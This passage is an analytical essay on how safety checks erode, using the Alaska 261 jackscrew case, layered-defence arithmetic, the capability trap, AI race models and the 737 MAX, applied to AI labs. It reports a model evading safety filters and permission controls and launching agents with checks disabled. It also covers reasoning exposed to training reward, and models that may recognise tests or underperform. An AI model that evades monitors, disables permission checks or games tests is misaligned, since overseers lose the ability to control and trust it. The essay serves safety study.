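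The manufacturer's own greasing interval had grown more than tenfold. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003), a letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that in 1964 Douglas specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours for the DC-9, from which the MD-80 series descends. The company's first maintenance planning documents gave 600 to 900 hours. The people who later chose 3,600 hours did not consider the designers' figure, and Boeing's design engineers did not know about the change. Rasmussen had warned of this kind of loss in his earlier paper, arguing that safe operation depends on the assumptions behind a risk analysis and that the people who run the equipment must keep checking that those assumptions still hold.

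The airline inspected for wear less often over the same period. In 1985 it did an end play check every 5,000 flight hours. By 1988 the interval was 26 months, or about 6,400 hours. In 1996 it became 30 months, which came to about 9,550 hours because the planes were flying more by then. The manufacturer recommended a check every 7,000 or 7,200 hours.

To justify the 1996 change, the airline showed maintenance histories from five planes to the FAA. The histories revealed problems with the greasing of some wing doors and elevator hinges, so the airline set shorter intervals for those parts. It did not consider the screw separately. The NTSB wrote that the airline and the FAA had apparently treated the lack of significant maintenance history for the screw as reason enough to inspect it less often.

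Mechanics last inspected the screw of the accident plane in September 1997. They measured 0.040 inch of play, the maximum allowed, and then 0.033 inch on a repeat check. The plane went back into service. Douglas expected about 0.001 inch of wear per 1,000 hours, which would have added less than 0.01 inch before the next inspection. The threads wore about ten times as fast as that and had lost about 90% of their thickness when they gave way, according to BTW Media's account of the NTSB report. The plane flew almost 9,000 more hours and crashed before its next inspection, which was due in March 2000. If the airline had kept to the manufacturer's interval, mechanics would have inspected the screw at least 1,800 flight hours before the crash.

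### How much the intervals mattered

After the crash, airlines across the country inspected the tail screws of similar planes. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that six of Alaska's 34 planes had problems, and five of the six failed the wear test. US Airways, which greased at the same 2,500-hour interval, had no problems in 62 planes. Chance alone would put all six problem planes in Alaska's fleet about once in 700 tries. Something other than the interval must have differed, most likely how well mechanics did the greasing. The accident plane fits this explanation, since the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that should have carried grease to the threads.

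The intervals still mattered because they determined how much harm one bad greasing could do. When the airline greased every 500 hours, a missed session left the screw on old grease for 1,000 hours. After 1996, a missed session could leave it on old grease for about 5,100 hours. The NTSB reasoned similarly and called the extension a direct cause of the excessive wear. US Airways may also have had a thin safety margin, but its mechanics apparently didn't use it up.

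Dekker writes of the inspection intervals, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." That is roughly right about the intervals, which the FAA had approved, but not about the airline's maintenance as a whole. In 1997 the airline switched to a different grease without the signatures and board approval that its own procedures required, although the NTSB ruled out the new grease as a reason for the wear. The NTSB also blamed the FAA. According to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002), it found that the FAA had repeatedly allowed longer intervals without good reason, and that its surveillance of the airline had been deficient for at least several years. Calling all of this drift makes some ordinary failures of supervision sound unavoidable.

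### Drift without a warning

As far as the record shows, nobody at Alaska Airlines looked at a worn thread in 1988 or 1991 and decided it was acceptable. This distinguishes drift from normalization of deviance, which begins with a warning or breach that people notice.

The warnings about these screws were old. In 1967 Douglas learned of six DC-9 screws whose nuts were wearing about six times as fast as they should, so it hardened the metal and introduced the end play check. In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines about three assemblies that had worn out in under 6,000 hours, and reminded them to grease every 600 hours. The planners who later stretched the intervals may never have thought about either report. The 1997 inspection comes closer to normalization, because mechanics noticed that the play had reached the 0.040-inch limit. But play at the limit was still allowed, so they could release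 the plane without breaking the rule.

Drift and normalization can also reinforce each other. In Morrison and Wears's simulation, savings move work toward the margin (drift), and managers then move the margin because crossing it did no harm (normalization). Someone looking for normalization can search the files for anomalies and the explanations people gave for them, but drift may leave only a series of approved changes, each of which looks harmless until someone compares the latest practice with the original.

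### Whether anyone can disprove a claim of drift

After any accident, an investigator can easily make the earlier changes look like a steady trend. In Dekker's account of flight 261, the greasing interval never falls as it goes from 300 hours to 2,550, and it reaches 1,000 in 1987. The NTSB's figure for 1987 is 500, which means the airline shortened the interval before it began to lengthen it. The size of the drift also depends on the starting point. The final interval was at least seven times what the designers had specified and about five times what the airline had used in 1987, but almost 30% shorter than what the manufacturer recommended in 1996.

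A worse problem is that the theory can't be proved wrong if only an accident can show where the safety limit lies. Any accident would count as proof that work had crossed the limit, while a year without one would mean only that work hadn't reached it yet.

Another objection is that the same local adaptation usually keeps systems working. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes Dekker as saying in 2004 that departures from procedure may be as common before good outcomes as before accidents. It also quotes Erik Hollnagel, who argues that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Rasmussen would have accepted much of this. He pointed out that civil servants can strike by following the rules. Local adaptation by itself is therefore not evidence of drift, and neither is pressure from costs or rivals, which nearly every company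 faces.

A claim of drift can be tested if the person making it picks a measure and a starting point before anything goes wrong. The claim fails if the company then tightens its checks about as often as it loosens them, because the changes look more like Rasmussen's random jostling than movement in one direction. It also fails if each longer interval followed measurements showing that the equipment could tolerate it, because then the company was learning. Finally, it fails if the checks would still catch as much as before, or if managers openly debated the greater risk and accepted it.

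By these standards, the case for drift at Alaska Airlines is fairly strong. After 1985 the airline shortened the greasing interval once, then lengthened it four times. It also lengthened the inspection interval twice. None of the recorded reasons for these extensions was a measurement of wear on the screw. The clean planes at US Airways count against the stronger claim that long intervals were enough to cause the crash. The evidence about AI companies is much thinner. Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and published its reason, but a single change can't establish a trend.

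Alaska Airlines knew exactly how its intervals had changed but had almost no record of the wear. It could have checked for drift if it had kept a history of wear readings for each plane. No rule required mechanics to record readings within the limits, and the NTSB later found that measurements taken on the plane were very unreliable.

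## How small gaps and routine wear add up

The worn screw on Alaska Airlines flight 261 had no backup, so its failure brought down the plane. AI companies try not to depend on a single check. They test a new model, block some of its dangerous answers, monitor what it does and have people review the results, so that one check may catch a danger another misses. This works well as long as the checks fail independently. But small gaps in several checks can together remove most of the protection, even when each check still looks sound.

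### The arithmetic of layers

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes that open, close and move. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because an accident happens only when holes in many slices line up.

Reason traced the holes to two sources. "Active failures" are slips and rule violations by people in direct contact with the hazard, such as the Chernobyl operators who switched off one safety system after another. "Latent conditions" come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures. These decisions aren't always mistakes. The conditions they create include understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that nobody can follow, and they can lie dormant for years. A company can find and fix latent conditions before anything goes wrong, but it can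 rarely predict the exact form an active failure will take.

Reason's paper has no numbers, but a simple example shows why small gaps matter. Suppose four checks each miss 10% of dangers, and a danger that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Together, the checks miss 0.1⁴ of dangers, or 1 in 10,000. If each check wears a little and misses 20%, together they miss 0.2⁴, or 16 in 10,000. The person in charge of any one check sees it catching 80% of dangers instead of 90%, which may not seem alarming, but the four together let through 16 times as many as before. Removing one of the original checks entirely would have done less damage, because the other three would have missed only 10 in 10,000.

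The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. If a shared cause disables all four checks 1% of the time, about 1 in 100 dangers will get through, rather than 1 in 10,000.

| Checks | Shared cause disables all of them | Dangers that get through, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Four, each missing 10% | Never | 1 |
| Three, each missing 10% | Never | 10 |
| Four, each missing 20% | Never | 16 |
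| Four, each missing 10% | 1% of the time | 101 |
| Four, each missing 20% | 1% of the time | 116 |
| Five, each missing 10% | 1% of the time | 100 |
| Four, each missing 10% | 0.5% of the time | 51 |

If a shared cause makes all the checks fail together 1% of the time, adding a fifth check barely reduces the risk, while halving the chance of that shared cause removes about half the risk. The NASA engineer Harry Jones (2025) likewise writes in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that no amount of backup equipment can push the chance of total failure below the chance of a shared-cause failure. He writes that shared causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. For a check that fails 10% of the time, shared causes would then make it fail 1% of the time, the figure used here. His estimate comes from machinery, though, and could be far off for tests of AI models.

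Hospital staff label x-rays, mark the patient's skin and review the record so that surgeons don't operate on the wrong side of the body. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, describes how one emergency can defeat all of these precautions. A hurried technician mislabels the x-ray, the patient is unconscious, and the surgeon first meets the patient in the operating room. A tight release date could do much the same in an AI company by shortening the tests and rushing the people who review them.

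### Checks that share a weakness

Outside review is less independent when the reviewers rely on the company's own evidence. METR assessed how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, METR relied mainly on what it knew of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. It may well have judged the evidence differently from Anthropic's staff, but if the benchmark scores had understated the model's abilities, they could have misled both organizations.

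Layered safety checks do sometimes work as intended. Anthropic's monitoring caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 got around safety filters or broken permission controls, and very rare cases in which it launched helper agents with permission checks disabled. In the cases with broken controls, one layer had already failed, and monitoring caught the result.

A more serious weakness went unnoticed through several models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this "chain of thought" can let monitors spot a plan to misbehave. The check depends on keeping the reasoning out of the scoring during training, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that earns a good score, whatever it is really doing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed the reasoning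 to the scoring program in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The same error had affected two models before it. In one of those two, a separate error had already exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of episodes.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, thinks someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples of what the scoring program received. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that 100 random ones include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would miss the smaller error about 99% of the time. An automated test could look for both errors by changing only the reasoning in a sample and seeing whether the score changed.

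Redwood speculates that this happened because many groups were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. That would be a latent condition in Reason's sense. The case also fits the definition of erosion fairly well, because the check lost some of its power across several models without anyone accepting the loss. The word "gradual" fits less well, since a programming error can do all its damage at once.

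The damage may also extend to other checks. Testers use a model's reasoning to judge whether bad behavior in a test was deliberate, so misleading reasoning can make a deliberate act look like a mistake. However, Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on this kind of monitoring in its case for safety, and Redwood does not consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work.

### When ordinary interruptions pile up

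Checks that depend on people can also fail when too many ordinary problems happen at once. In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. The KLM crew was nearing its limit on working hours, cloud was drifting down the runway, and the control tower's messages were garbled. None of these was especially unusual. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) uses a computer model to show how such interruptions can together overwhelm people who could have dealt with any one of them.

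In the model, interruptions wait in a queue until someone resolves them. People normally resolve 10 a minute and want to clear the queue within a minute. Stress is the pace they need divided by their normal pace, so 15 waiting interruptions produce a stress of 1.5. Some stress makes people work faster, which shrinks the queue. Above a certain level, stress slows them down and causes more mistakes, and any interruption they handle wrongly stays in the queue. The queue then grows, stress rises, and they slow down further.

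The tipping point is the level of stress beyond which people resolve interruptions more slowly than new ones arrive. Rudolph and Repenning's simulated organization recovered when they raised arrivals by 100% for one minute, but collapsed when they raised them by 120% for one minute, even though arrivals had gone back to normal. When they kept the average arrival rate the same but doubled the variation around it, the organization coped for more than fifty minutes and then collapsed within a few minutes.

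A heavier normal workload brings the tipping point closer, and an organization already working at its maximum can't absorb even a small surge. Adding staff moves the tipping point further away but doesn't remove it. People nearing the tipping point can also think they are succeeding, because they resolve more interruptions than usual just before their performance falls.

The model assumes that performance rises and then falls with stress. That idea came from experiments that gave electric shocks to mice in a maze, and critics doubt that it applies as widely as people claim. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for work that people must finish within minutes or hours, and they leave out email and other interruptions that can safely wait. Their results come from simulations, not from measurements of real organizations, so they offer little evidence about a safety team that is overworked for a year.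 They are more relevant to a night when several serious alarms go off together.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts suits that situation, because pausing the work should also stop the model from producing new alarms. Rudolph and Repenning recommend setting such rules in advance and following them without debate under pressure. Their example is the fixed hour at which climbers on Everest must turn back, however close they are to the summit, because exhausted climbers are bad at making that decision on the spot.

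For less urgent alerts, the more likely problem is that people stop reading them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around filters and controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to 100 cases per million outputs, and false alarms would add to that. If a company's models produce more alerts each month and the number of reviewers stays the same, the monitoring will catch less even though nobody has changed it.

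AI companies can fail to act on warnings, as happened before OpenAI's 2026 security incident. A missed warning doesn't by itself show that reviewers were overloaded, because it may have gone to the wrong team or looked harmless. Companies could show whether their reviewers are keeping up by publishing how many alerts arrive, how many of them staff close, and how long that takes. Rudolph and Repenning suggest watching for a growing backlog together with a rate of work that rises and then falls.

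### Postponed upkeep

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from cars to chemicals, to describe a slower kind of failure. An organization's output depends on how many hours people work and on its capability, meaning how much each hour produces. Without maintenance, training and improvement, capability declines, but slowly. A manager who is behind schedule can therefore cut this upkeep and see output rise at once. After this "grace period", capability falls and output falls too. The manager is then further behind and has even more reason to cut upkeep. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

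Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how well pressure works. Suppose a manager demands more effort and gets the equivalent of six extra hours of work a week from each employee. Two come from shorter breaks, and the other four come from skipped training and maintenance. The manager sees only the six hours, so the pressure seems to have worked three times as well as it did. According to the paper, companies also often promote people who rescue troubled projects over people who keep projects out of trouble.

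The chemical company Du Pont spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry leaders did, yet its equipment was available 10% to 15% less of the time. Much of the money went to repairing breakdowns. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted a planned maintenance program and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants that adopted the program may already have been better run, so it may not explain the whole difference.

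Getting out of the trap usually makes things worse for a while. At a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months of a similar program, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58.

An invented example shows how the same trap could affect safety tests. A team works 40 hours a week, spending 32 on running tests and 8 on keeping them up to date. To meet a release date, it stops the updates and spends all 40 hours running tests, an increase of 25%. Without updates, the tests lose 2% of their remaining power to catch problems each week. For the first 11 weeks the team still catches more than before, because the extra hours outweigh the wear. After a year it catches only as much as it would with about 14 hours of fully up-to-date testing (40 × 0.98⁵²), less than half of the original 32.

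Managers of a factory in the capability trap eventually notice the problem because machines break and output falls. But the team in the example would still be running 25% more tests than before and finishing them on time, so a manager who counted only completed tests would see a lasting improvement. The errors that exposed Claude's reasoning are a real example of neglected upkeep. Redwood estimates that a process to catch most of them would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build, but nobody would have seen the incidents it prevented.

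Repenning and Sterman add that improvements wear out faster where products and people change often. AI companies fit that description. When an experienced tester leaves, the company may lose the knowledge of why a test exists or which results to distrust. But a departure doesn't always weaken safety checks. Even if OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which the company denies, protection fell only if the team's work stopped or the people who took it over did it less well. The number of people who left would be weaker evidence of that than whether OpenAI kept up its slower, deeper tests.

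### Tests that models have outgrown

Safety tests also wear out as models improve. Once models reach the top of a test's range, the test is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. How much protection the company loses depends on what it used the test for.

On two virology planning tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. These tests can provide little new information about later models, but tests that have already triggered protections can become obsolete without making anyone less safe. Anthropic already treats its models as able to help someone with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and it applies the protections this requires.

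Ruling out a danger is harder. Anthropic's recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the company's automated tests of AI research, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It still concluded that the model falls short of its threshold for automating such research. The most important evidence was that staff who used the model in their daily work found it nowhere near able to replace them. In April 2026, Anthropic had called such reports from staff "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". In June, Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this finding was much less clear than for earlier models.

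Dropping a test that every new model passes loses nothing, but replacing it with staff judgment may weaken the safety check. People who work with a slightly better model every few months may get used to each one and raise their threshold for what counts as dangerous, whereas a fixed score would not change. There is no direct evidence that this has happened at Anthropic, and its staff may notice weaknesses that an automated test would miss.

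Anthropic has also built a replacement test, CoBench, which is some evidence against a simple decline in its checks. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 fell short. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suspects that a quirk of the test explains this. It may be right, but it is then using staff opinion to judge a test that was supposed to supplement staff opinion.

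A test of political and social manipulation is a more worrying case. A version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to be saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt. But if a company discounts high scores on a test it considers saturated, the test can no longer trigger any protection, and that gap remains until a better test replaces it. In biology, Anthropic resolved similar doubt by assuming the model was dangerous.

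Evaluators can at least see saturation in the scores. Models may also learn to recognize tests, in which case a good result could mean only that the model detected that it was being watched. Redwood warns that training a model on staged temptations, or similar material, could teach it to recognize tests. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of Mythos 5.1 deliberately underperforming. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

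If a model could reliably recognize tests, that ability would be a shared cause of failure for tests of biology, hacking and honesty, and adding more tests of the same kind would help very little. For hardware, Jones recommends backups that use different technologies and come from different manufacturers. AI companies could similarly combine tests with checks that depend less on a model's behavior, such as the detectors OpenAI uses to read a model's internal activity.

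## How competition leads developers to skip checks

Updating tests, reading alerts and adding an independent kind of monitoring all take staff and computing power that an AI company could use to finish its next model sooner. A race to build superintelligence would probably divert time and resources from safety research, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The usual argument is that safety checks take time, and a developer that takes longer than its rivals falls behind, losing revenue and influence over how safely anyone builds AI. On this argument, even a developer that cares about safety has a reason to cut its own checks to stay near the front.

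If the argument is right, replacing the people in charge with more conscientious ones would change little, because they would face the same choice.

### How well each step holds up

Some checks take much less time than others. Monitoring runs alongside a model and uses computing power without adding weeks to the schedule, and staff can run many tests while engineers prepare a release. Safety work can also save time later, as planned maintenance did at Du Pont. But a check can protect people only if a bad result can delay the release.

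Whether a developer loses its position by delaying depends on what its rivals do. Many people treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, a developer that slows down loses less ground than it might expect, because its rivals may also feel less hurried. But it can't be sure of that in advance, and it falls behind if it's wrong.

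A slower developer doesn't necessarily lose revenue, because customers, courts and employees can reward safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) notes that a safer airline may pay lower wages and insurance premiums and charge higher fares. There is some sign of this in AI. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and within days its app reached the top of Apple's download charts, as Axios reported in *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

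Anthropic's customers were also reacting to a public dispute. Companies can compete on safety, but mainly on the parts outsiders can observe. Customers can't see whether testers had six weeks or two, so they can hardly reward the company that allowed six. Rose makes the same point about airlines, which may invest the wrong amount in safety if they know more about it than passengers and insurers do. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to discourage the largest disasters.

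The claim about influence matters most to careful developers, but leading the field helps safety only if the leader behaves differently from the company that would otherwise lead. A developer that keeps its lead by cutting checks gives up some of that difference. Cutting a little could still be worth it to gain a lot of influence, but judging that requires estimates of both amounts, which the argument doesn't include.

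### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

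If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and the other teams get 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". A disaster gives every team 0. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth at most *s* − *D* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

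(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be while still winning, so it chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and his coauthors give the same formula.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. At 0.6, for example, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, and it would value winning at almost 0.4 and losing at 0.3. If the lead doubles to 0.4, the leader can choose 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, there is no risk.

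With a lead of 0.2, the race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the second team. Either would have done better by losing to a completely safe opponent, which is worth 0.5. They still cut precautions because each can gain by being slightly less safe than the other expects. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which each team reduces its precautions a little, then a little more in response to the others, until no team gains by reducing them further.

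The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are accepting, so their step-by-step increase in risk does not count as erosion. Real managers who shorten their tests to match a rival's, one release at a time, may not know how much risk they are accepting. In that case, the same incentives would produce erosion.

### More teams, more information and some luck

Armstrong and colleagues calculated the overall risk by averaging over random capabilities. The table shows results from their formulas for an enmity of 0.5, with each team's capability equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

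| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability varies so widely that caution sets a team back little by comparison. If capability ranges from 0 to 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

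Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always the safest. In the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than those that know only their own, but this order can reverse. For example, if capability ranges from 0 to 2, two teams run a 23% risk when they know both capabilities, compared with 19% when each knows only its own.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk. With a lead of 0.2, lowering enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and shared discoveries as ways to lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to a pledge by AI companies to share extraordinary profits, which should make losing less painful.

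These percentages come from a simplified model and are not estimates for real companies. In the model, the teams choose once, the highest score wins for certain, and giving up a unit of safety always adds a unit of speed. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the conclusions change.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck to the race model, so a team slightly behind may still win. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety improves a team's odds only slightly. They found that public information about the teams' positions is safer than private information, unless even a small lead almost guarantees victory. Rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, and this usually outweighs the danger when they learn they are close.

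A larger lead may not always reduce risk. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a larger lead lowers the risk when rivals are only mildly hostile and raises it when they are very hostile.

### Rivals who can respond to each other

Companies can also slow down, watch what their rivals do and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI models get ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

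If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome, and purely selfish firms can hold back without a government telling them to. In between, they may do either. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favor restraint. Secrecy discourages it, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite about information, because the teams in their model can't respond to a rival who cheats.

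The firms in this model know how dangerous their work is, but real executives have to guess. Those who underestimate the danger may race even when restraint would be in their own interest.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each devote a share of their computing power to making AI more capable. The period it covers begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, racing companies complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. If only one company follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller.

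Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and he sets the strength of the rivalry so that companies race at the speed he assumed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race, but it is more useful for comparing remedies. If every company raised the share of its computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan makes a similar objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

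*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people behave as race models predict. In the experiment, 338 participants played a race in pairs over at least five rounds. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

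The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an opponent's unsafe choice raised the odds by 80% to 90%, other things being equal. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

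In this game, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and no player had a company at stake. Still, the ratchet depends on people copying a rival's last move, and players did this even when the danger to themselves was large.

### Financial pressure and accidents

Few studies have directly measured how competition affects safety checks in AI companies. In other industries, researchers have measured how safety changes when companies are short of money or close to missing a financial target.

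Rose followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, roughly profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical variation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average rate for the 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when she compared each airline with its own record, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

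The effect was strongest at the smallest airlines in her sample, and she found no clear effect at the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may raise money more easily, or that regulators watch them more closely. She also found no increase in accident risk after the government stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, which exposed airlines to much more competition. Competition may therefore matter less for safety than whether a company can still afford its checks.

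A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University, found instead that accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. The likelihood fell by 7% for every 10% that profit was above or below the target. An airline well above its target has little to gain from cutting corners, and one well below can't reach the target by doing so.

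Earnings forecasts seem to have a similar effect on workplace injuries. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, combined government injury records with the financial accounts of listed US companies. Their sample covered 868 firms and 35,350 yearly workplace records, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). Injury rates were 5% to 15% higher when a firm met or just beat analysts' forecasts. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

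Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that the link between financial targets and injuries was weaker in highly unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In all three cases, injuries were more expensive for the employer.

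Proving that money causes these differences is hard, because a badly run firm may be both poor and dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, come closest. Using injury records from 2002 to 2009, they found that a typical increase in a firm's debt relative to its assets was followed by 5.6% more injuries the next year. They then studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the price of oil. The results imply that a typical rise in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. An unmeasured difference between firms could explain any one of these results, but is less likely to explain all three.

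Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a typical increase in the injury rate was associated with a 6.1% lower firm value. Cutting safety therefore probably hurt many owners, even if it helped managers through a difficult year. Outside scrutiny can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms followed by more analysts, although analysts also produce the forecasts that managers strain to meet.

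Across these studies, pressure changes accident and injury rates by roughly 5% to 15%, far less than the collapse of safety in the race model. But falls, cuts and damaged planes happen every year, so managers see the results of reducing safety efforts and pay for some of them. An AI company that weakens a check against a rare catastrophe may see no such results, and most of the victims of a catastrophe would be neither its staff nor its customers. The effect on such checks could be considerably larger than 15%, but injury records can't show how much larger.

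### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The plane's history shows how competition can shape a series of design choices. Barkett and colleagues trace that history to Airbus's announcement of the A320neo, a rival plane with more efficient engines. Boeing could design a new aircraft or modify the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper. It also let Boeing certify the result as a variant of an existing plane and spare airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots.

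The new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first intended MCAS for rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. It later expanded what the software could do and let it rely on a single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air. Each change was assessed as acceptable.

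The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In both crashes, the sensor MCAS was using gave false readings, and the software repeatedly forced the nose down.

The day before the first crash, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on the same plane, and an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the system. The captain reported the warnings but not the switches the crew had used to save the flight, so the next day's crew took off without that information.

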